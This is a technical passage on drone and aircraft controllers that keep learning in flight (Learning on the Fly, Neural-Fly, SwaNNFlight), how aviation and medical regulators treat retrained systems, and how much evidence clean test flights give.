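Pan and colleagues at the University of Zurich fit most of the offline cycle into a few seconds of flight. In their method, Learning on the Fly, a drone receives commands 50 times a second while two training programs run in parallel on a workstation.

Every three seconds, one program retrains three small networks to predict the difference between the measured acceleration and the acceleration given by a simple simulator. For hovering, it trains them on only the last two seconds of flight, or 100 records. It then corrects the simulator with the average of the three predictions, which reduces the effect of any one network fitting the small dataset badly.

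The other program retrains the policy in the corrected simulator every five seconds. It runs ten simulated drones for 30 rounds of 150 steps, or 45,000 steps in total, compared with 20 million for Swift's fine-tuning. Each retraining takes about 1.5 seconds, and the control loop then switches to the new policy without human approval.

So few steps are enough because the simulator is differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a small change in any policy parameter would change the simulated flight. For a single step, in simplified form,

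∂reward/∂φ = ∂reward/∂state · ∂state/∂command · ∂command/∂φ

where φ is a parameter of the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate this effect by comparing many noisy attempts. To save time, the team calculates these derivatives through the simple physics only, although the simulated motion includes the learned correction. Calculating them through the correction networks as well took about 30% longer and brought no clear improvement.

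The claim of adaptation "within 5 seconds" refers to computing time. Three policy updates take 4.5 seconds to compute, but they happen once every five seconds, so they span 10 to 15 seconds of flight.

Pan and colleagues compared hovering errors in a detailed simulator. The table gives each controller's average distance from the target, in metres, after it had settled. Settling took about 30 seconds for Learning on the Fly and about 10 seconds for the other controllers.

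| Controller | No disturbance | Small disturbance | Large disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original policy, not adapted | 0.128 | 0.328 | 1.228 |
| L1-MPC | 0.091 | 0.134 | 0.552 |
| DATT | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Learning on the Fly | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.105 |

L1-MPC plans its commands with a model and a running estimate of the disturbance. DATT feeds a similar estimate into a policy trained by reinforcement learning, whose network does not change in flight. The large disturbance was a constant acceleration of 2 m/s² along each of three axes, or about a third of gravity in total. The team chose it to lie outside DATT's training range, which went up to only 1 m/s² per axis.

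Within the range, DATT did as well as the method that kept learning. A frozen network can therefore adapt to many changes if it receives an estimate of what has changed, much as SkyDreamer adjusts its path when its battery drains. Its disadvantage compared with a network that keeps learning is greatest when the change is unlike anything in training.

The path-following results, also from the simulator, were mixed. On a circle with no disturbance, the average error was 0.167 m for Learning on the Fly and 0.058 m for DATT. Under the large disturbance, DATT crashed and Learning on the Fly had an error of 0.349 m. These figures cover only the last 10 seconds of each 60-second flight, so they exclude errors made while the policy was first adapting.

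In the real flights, the team attached a stand to the smaller of two drones, which raised its mass from 190 to 260 grams, and blew a fan at it diagonally. The hovering policy compensated after two or three updates. The larger drone, whose dynamics differed greatly from those in training, tracked a figure-of-eight more accurately within a few updates. These flights show that the method works outside the simulator, but not that it beats L1-MPC or DATT there. Motion capture supplied the drone's position, so the flights avoided the drifting position estimates that Swift had to handle.

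Five seconds is fast for retraining, but a gust can pass in less time. In the simulator, the policy coped with a disturbance of 0.5 m/s² per axis that reversed every 15 seconds. Just after a reversal, a policy that has learned to cancel the old push faces a change of 1 m/s² along each axis. If the wind reversed every five seconds, each update would arrive at about the time the wind it was trained on ended.

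The method can also create its own bad data, because a biased estimate of the acceleration error changes the policy, which determines what flight data comes next. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to make the drone explore where its model is uncertain. A false reading may also continue to affect the network weights after it has left the two-second buffer.

### Changing only a few numbers

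Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues at Caltech published in 2022, divides the learning between the ground and the air. On the ground, the team trained a network on about 12 minutes of drone flight in different winds. The network learned a set of features, patterns in the aerodynamic force that recur in every wind. In flight, the features stay frozen and only the coefficients that combine them change:

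aerodynamic force ≈ a₁ · φ₁(x) + a₂ · φ₂(x) + …

Here x is the drone's current motion, each φ is a learned feature and each a is a coefficient. As an invented example, let φ₁ be 1 and φ₂ be the speed in metres per second. If the coefficients in one wind are 2 and 0.5, the predicted force at 4 m/s is 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 newtons. If the wind strengthens, the controller changes the two coefficients and can then predict the force at speeds the drone has not flown at.

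The adaptation rule uses the error in the predicted force and the drone's tracking error. It also contains a term that pulls the coefficients towards zero, as L did for the weights in the NF-15B. Because there are so few coefficients, the controller can update them at every control step. O'Connell and colleagues tested it in a wind tunnel at up to 12.1 m/s, about twice the highest wind speed in the training data, and report much smaller tracking errors than with established adaptive controllers.

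Engineers can screen the 12 minutes of data and test the frozen features before flight, but they cannot screen the measurements that set the coefficients. Having few coefficients limits the kinds of mistakes the controller can make, but a wrong coefficient can still produce a harmful command. It also limits what the controller can correct for. If damage produces a force that no combination of the features resembles, updating the coefficients faster won't help.

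### Sending a new network to a flying drone

El Mabsout, Roozkhosh and colleagues published SwaNNFlight in 2023. Their firmware lets small drones built from ordinary parts update their policy without landing. The drone sends its observations by radio to a ground station, which retrains the policy and sends back a new network. The drone switches to the new network in flight, and its policy stays fixed until the next switch.

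The team reports that adapting a simulator-trained policy in this way cut power consumption by nearly half. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the new network handles emergencies as well as the old one.

Forgetting is a particular risk here. Five minutes of hovering at 50 records a second produces 15,000 transitions and hardly any sharp turns. A policy retrained on those transitions alone may hover more efficiently but lose some of its ability to turn, much as the taxiing controller lost its ability to handle part of the Atlanta runway.

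SwaNNFlight addresses this problem with an anchor critic. A critic is a network that estimates the value of actions, like the Q functions described earlier. One critic evaluates the policy on data from the real drone, and the anchor critic evaluates it on situations from the original simulation. Training has to keep both scores high, so the policy cannot improve its hovering by getting worse at everything else. The anchor critic preserves only behaviour that the simulation covers, and it may preserve faulty behaviour where the simulation is wrong.

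Learning on the Fly has no acceptance test for new networks, but the ground station could run one before sending a network over the radio link. It could use the kind of paired test that revealed the taxiing controller's regression. An anchor critic cannot replace such a test, because it influences training only through an average score.

### Comparing offline and online learning

The systems differ in how much they can change as well as in how fast.

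| System | Speed of adaptation | What changes in flight | Time for screening | Protection if adaptation goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline cycle, as on the X-62A | Hours, between flights | No learned parameters | Hours or longer | Tests before flight, safety trips and pilots |
| X-15 | Continuous | Gains | None | Pilot could disengage the system |
| NF-15B | Continuous | Weights of a correcting network | None | Floating limiter and automatic return to a conventional controller |
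| Citation II | Continuous, after 20 to 25 seconds of initial learning | Local model and cost estimate | None, apart from live monitoring | Engineers could intervene |
| Learning on the Fly | About 10 to 15 seconds | Simulator correction and policy | Seconds, without an approval step | Later updates may correct mistakes |
| Neural-Fly | Every control step | A few coefficients | Before flight for the features, none for the coefficients | Frozen features and a pull towards zero |
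| SwaNNFlight | One retraining and radio transfer | Whole policy | Between network swaps | Anchor critic against forgetting |

An automatic data filter in an online learner would only partly replace screening on the ground, because a broken sensor and a broken wing both produce a sudden difference between the predicted and measured motion. The Abu Dhabi team's in-flight check replaced accelerometer readings that differed too much from the prediction, which was right for a saturated sensor. In an online learner, the same check might reject the first evidence that the aircraft had really changed. Engineers on the ground can compare the reading with camera images, other sensors and what happened later in the flight, but an online controller can't reliably tell a sensor fault from a real change in the aircraft without a second, independent measurement at that moment.

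An offline team can also keep a rare event in the training set for years. The Citation's model gave almost no weight to data more than a second old, and the drone's hovering buffer held two seconds of data. A short memory helps a controller adapt when the vehicle's behaviour is changing, but it also discards data from rare dangerous events. If a drone nearly hits an obstacle and then hovers safely for a minute, its recent data no longer contains the near miss.

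For slow changes such as motor wear, the offline cycle is usually the better choice, because the aircraft can wait for a tested update. Learning in flight is most justified when the change is sudden, falls outside the training range and leaves the aircraft controllable long enough for the controller to learn. Even then, the NF-15B's arrangement seems safer than an unrestricted policy update, because its limiter and conventional controller did not depend on what the network had learned. However, a conventional controller may be poorly suited to a damaged aircraft, so returning to it is not always safe. The next section covers whether regulators allow learning in operation.

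Flights under online learning can also supply data for offline retraining. Their logs are harder to reuse, because no single frozen policy produced them. To find out whether a dangerous command came from the original controller or from something it learned in flight, engineers need the parameters in use at that moment as well as the sensor readings. For Learning on the Fly, that means storing each policy with the data from the roughly five seconds it flew. On the NF-15B, the airborne computer recorded a set of the network's signals whenever the pilot engaged it, and engineers retrieved the file after landing.

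## What aviation and medical regulators require of retrained systems

Aviation authorities treat controllers that stay fixed in service very differently from those that keep learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the first kind "learned AI" and the second "learning AI". Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, developers may record data in service, train a learned system further on it and deploy the result, but they must show each time that the new version is safe.

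Nobody can examine each version of a learning AI before it takes control, so the safety case would have to cover the learning process instead. The FAA warns that such a system may learn something inaccurate and get worse. It suggests that new rules may be necessary, for example on active monitoring or repeated certification. The agency gave research on learning AI a lower priority and expected it to stay at an early stage for more than three years. The Citation team tested its learning procedure instead of a finished controller, but on research flights, for which the FAA accepts a lower level of safety than for scheduled passenger services.

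### Rules in force, guidance and drafts

The binding US rules are the general ones for aircraft systems, which require a designer to show that a system performs its intended function and doesn't create an unacceptable hazard. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned AI, but expects the existing guidance on how to comply with them to be inadequate. Software engineers normally trace each part of a program back to a written requirement, which they cannot do for the thousands of weights in a neural network.

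In the European Union, the binding texts are the 2018 aviation Basic Regulation and the AI Act, which amends it and entered into force in August 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still working on the detailed requirements, which it listed in a September paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The main rulemaking text is Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from November 2025. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, but EASA's paper lists only the first.

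Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives the most detailed guidance, although EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. The agency released Proposed Issue 03 for comment in June 2026.

SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) give a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's page on EUROCAE's website gives 31 December 2026. No notice of publication has been found so far.

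| Document | Status in early October 2026 | Learning covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Non-binding guidance, March 2024 | Supervised, with first objectives for unsupervised |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, comment period over | Adds reinforcement learning |
| EASA proposal 2025-07 | Proposed specifications, not adopted | Supervised and unsupervised |
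| FAA roadmap, Version I | Non-binding plan, July 2024 | Learned AI, with no separate criteria for reinforcement learning |
| SAE International and EUROCAE standard | Draft | Learned AI, according to the FAA |

The most important gap in Issue 02 is reinforcement learning, because many of the controllers described so far, including the F-16 agents and Swift, were trained with it. Issue 02 deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The document therefore suits the taxiing Cessna's network, which learned from images labelled with the aircraft's position, better than it suits an agent trained by trial and error. The proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and covers operations with no person present. EASA (2026) took comments on it until 12 August, so those parts may still change.

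EASA also limits how much may depend on a network. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or lower, and unsupervised learning only at level D. This would normally exclude a network with full authority over an airliner's control surfaces. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause loss of control, so learned flight controllers will probably enter civil use on these aircraft first.

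Guidance can still become a requirement for a particular aircraft. The FAA sets criteria for individual projects in issue papers and special conditions, and EASA can refer to its concept paper in a similar document. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has consulted on a special condition for machine-learning systems that cites the earlier Issue 01 of EASA's paper.

### What EASA asks of training data

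EASA's data requirements start from the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component has to work. Developers describe the domain with parameters such as wind speed or image brightness, and the data has to be complete and representative for it.

The data must cover combinations of parameters as well as each parameter separately. For a landing drone, engineers might divide wind, battery voltage, payload and approach speed into four bands each, which gives 256 combinations. If 300 flights fell into these at random, each band would contain about 75 flights, but about 79 combinations would contain none. In practice, the missing combinations would be the dangerous ones, such as a strong wind with a nearly empty battery, because operators avoid them and screening may delete the few such flights that exist.

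EASA allows the permitted range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. A team without data on flights in strong wind with a weak battery could therefore exclude that combination from the domain, but the drone would then have to avoid it in service. If the team deleted the dangerous flights without replacing them or restricting the drone, the training data would not cover all the conditions of use.

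EASA's advice on unusual data is close to what the earlier cases support. EASA asks developers to detect and remove "inliers", a statistical term for wrong values that lie within the normal range, such as a height reading of 0.6 m at a true height of 0.3 m. Developers also have to identify edge cases, and to detect outliers and novelties, but these have to be "managed" rather than removed. A correctly recorded hard landing may be an outlier, but EASA doesn't require developers to delete it. EASA also doesn't specify whether to label it, give it less weight or use it only to correct the simulator.

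Label quality is a separate requirement. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the safety cost serve a similar purpose to labels, so it would make sense to check them just as carefully.

Traceability means that developers can follow each piece of data from its origin to its final use. This path is longer for a controller trained in simulation than for a labelled image. Swift's 20 million steps of fine-tuning depended on residual models fitted to about 50 seconds of flight. If a sensor was faulty in one of those flights, the team would need to find every simulator correction based on that flight's data and every policy trained with those corrections.

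Developers also have to specify how independent the test data is from the training data. A drone that logs 50 steps a second may move only 3 cm between steps. If engineers assign individual steps at random to the training and test sets, almost every test step will have a near-copy in the training set, and the test result will look better than it should. Dividing the data by whole flights is safer, and dividing it by day or vehicle is safer still. If engineers train on a test flight that went wrong, that flight is no longer independent evidence.

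Learned models may also do some of the screening, as the value model in RECAP does when it labels a robot's actions. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may need no formal qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. By that standard, a team that let a model delete flight records automatically would need evidence about the model as well as the controller.

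### Data from service and changes to the model

Under Issue 02, EASA wants systems to record operational data to monitor safety continuously and help investigate accidents and incidents. Developers must also monitor whether the system stays within its design domain and detect inputs that fall outside it. EASA advises them to check the recorded data for gradual distribution shift, which it calls model drift.

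A log that is good enough for an investigation may not be fit for training. EASA's data requirements apply to all data used for training, testing and verification, so data from in-service flights would have to meet them too. In-service data can also be one-sided, for example if the system keeps full records only when an alarm sounds.

The FAA also sees data from service as a way to find faults quickly and judge how urgently to correct them. Frequent updates are therefore an opportunity, but each one must be assured, which limits how often they can happen. The agency says future methods should be sufficient and proportional for a revision, but does not specify what that would mean for a retrained network. The X-62A teams updated their agents within hours, but they were flying a military test aircraft and did not need civil approval for each version.

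EASA recommends strict version control, so that only tested and approved models enter service. This works for a frozen controller with a version number, but not for a controller like the one in Learning on the Fly, which replaced its policy every five seconds.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally have to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a software change could significantly alter a medical device's safety or effectiveness. They can describe later changes in the original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without applying each time.

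The FDA first issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Innolitics, a medical software consultancy, the 2024 guidance recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The method covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update itself.

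An invented example is a program that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The plan could contain the following:

- Data: which hospitals supply the new scans, who labels them, and how the manufacturer keeps the test scans out of training.
- Retraining: what triggers it, and which parts of the network may change.
- Testing: a minimum detection rate for each type of scanner, and no loss of accuracy on the old ones.
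- Update: how hospitals receive the new version and learn what has changed, and how the manufacturer monitors it.

A retrained version could go to hospitals without another application only if it passed. Changing the program to look for tumours would be outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

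Such a plan is attractive for flight control because the manufacturer has to commit to the data rules and pass marks before seeing the results. The stroke program's answer doesn't change the next scan, so engineers can run the old and new versions on the same stored scans and compare both with the confirmed diagnoses. But they cannot learn from stored flights how a new flight controller would perform, because its commands affect what it encounters next, and they have no equivalent of a diagnosis to confirm that a particular command was right. A doctor may also have time to check a doubtful scan, while a pilot may have only a second or two to correct a bad command.

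An artificial pancreas is a closer comparison to a flight controller, because it gives insulin and then measures blood sugar that its own dose has altered. Passing tests on stored measurements would not be enough for such a device, and its developers would also need to run closed-loop tests.

The FAA's roadmap has no equivalent of these plans. A plan for the landing drone might allow retraining on new flights within the approved range of wind and battery voltage, while keeping the network's inputs, its reward and the acceptance tests unchanged. Changing the motor or the reward would require new approval. The hardest part would be choosing acceptance tests strict enough to justify approving a controller before it has been trained.

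### What 100 clean flights prove

If a controller fails on a fraction p of flights, the chance of n flights in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p         = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 clean flights, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the controller fails on fewer than about 3% of flights. A controller that fails on average once in 50 flights would still have a 13% chance of passing this test. One failure in the 100 flights would raise the bound to about 4.7%.

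Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million flights would take 3 million flights without a failure. The usual target for catastrophic failures on large aeroplanes is about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for some 340,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate that by testing alone. Airliner certification therefore depends heavily on analysing the design, which becomes difficult when a neural network replaces code that engineers can trace to requirements.

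The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the team made the 100 flights over five days, 20 per day, and the failure depends on the weather, each day's flights repeat nearly the same test. With only five independent trials, the upper bound rises from 3% to 45%.

The trials must also represent the conditions in service. If strong gusts occur on 2% of flights, 100 representative flights will include about two with gusts. Two flights without a failure are compatible with a failure rate in gusts of up to 78%. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by flying more often in gusts, but they must then report the gust results separately or weight them by how common gusts are in service.

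Repeated retraining also weakens the test. A version that fails on 3% of flights has about a 5% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure. If a team tests up to 20 such versions and releases the first to pass, it has a 62% chance of finding one that passes. The team could then report 100 clean flights, all genuine, for a controller no better than the versions it rejected. A fair report has to include the rejected versions, and the accepted version needs a further set of flights that played no part in choosing it.

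### How much evidence a retrained version inherits

Strictly, 100 clean flights by version 7 are evidence only about version 7. In its guidebook on testing AI systems, the US Department of Defense (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons evaluators struggle to generalise from particular tests. Retraining is a configuration change that can alter every parameter in the network.

An old flight would count fully for the new version if the new version gave exactly the same commands throughout. Engineers can check this by running the new version on the logged inputs. A retrained network's commands will almost always differ at least a little, and small differences can grow in closed loop.

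Starting from nothing with every version would be wasteful, though. The new version's failures consist of old failures that remain and regressions, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + regression rate

Flights of the old version limit the first term, its failure rate, and paired simulations of both versions can limit the second, the rate of regressions. With 100 clean flights by the old version, the first term is below 3%. If 10,000 representative paired simulations show no regression, the second is below 0.03% in the simulator. The two limits add up to about 3.03%, and they hold together with at least 90% confidence. Without the old evidence, 20 flights of the new version with no failures would give a 95% upper bound of 14%.

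This is a good argument for reusing simulation and regression tests, but it depends on the simulator reproducing the regressions that would occur in flight. If it reproduces only one in ten, the second term rises to 0.3%. If it doesn't simulate gusts, it gives no limit on regressions in gusts, however many runs the team makes. The old flights must also represent the conditions in which the new version will fly.

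The argument also cannot show that retraining made the aircraft safer. Its bound is never lower than the one for the old version, so a team that claims an improvement needs evidence from the new version. The allowance for regressions also grows with each update. If the allowance is 0.3% per update, it reaches 3% after ten updates, which is as large as the original uncertainty. The team would need new flights well before the tenth update.

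Regression tests should include both new cases and known failures, such as the runway positions that the taxiing controller could no longer handle after retraining. A fixed list shows immediately if an old fault has returned, but repeated use gradually fits the controller to the list. For each release, engineers can therefore also draw new starting states and gusts from the same ranges in the simulator and test both the old and new versions on them.

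Evidence about an unchanged safety controller is easier to reuse after the learned controller is retrained, but the combined failure rate can still change. If the learned controller triggers a takeover on 1 flight in 100, and the safety controller fails in 1 takeover in 1,000, the combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000 flights. If a retrained version triggers takeovers five times as often, the rate rises to 1 in 20,000, even with the same safety controller. The rate could rise further if takeovers begin at higher speeds or steeper angles than those at which the safety controller was tested.

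The FAA lists this kind of protection, which it calls runtime assurance, as a research topic. It asks how much confidence is enough to accept that the backup can guarantee safety and, if it can, why it isn't the primary system. The rover's safety controller suggests an answer to the second question, because it prevented collisions but was poor at reaching the target.

Before redeployment, reasonable evidence would therefore begin with the paired simulations and a test of the safety controller from the states in which the new version hands over control. Engineers would then run supervised flights, concentrating on conditions where the two versions' commands differ most. Because they would choose these flights for their difficulty, they could not count them as ordinary service flights in the 3/n formula. They would use them mainly to check the simulator's predictions of the new version's behaviour.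 A large disagreement would cast doubt on the 10,000 simulated runs, even if every real flight landed safely.
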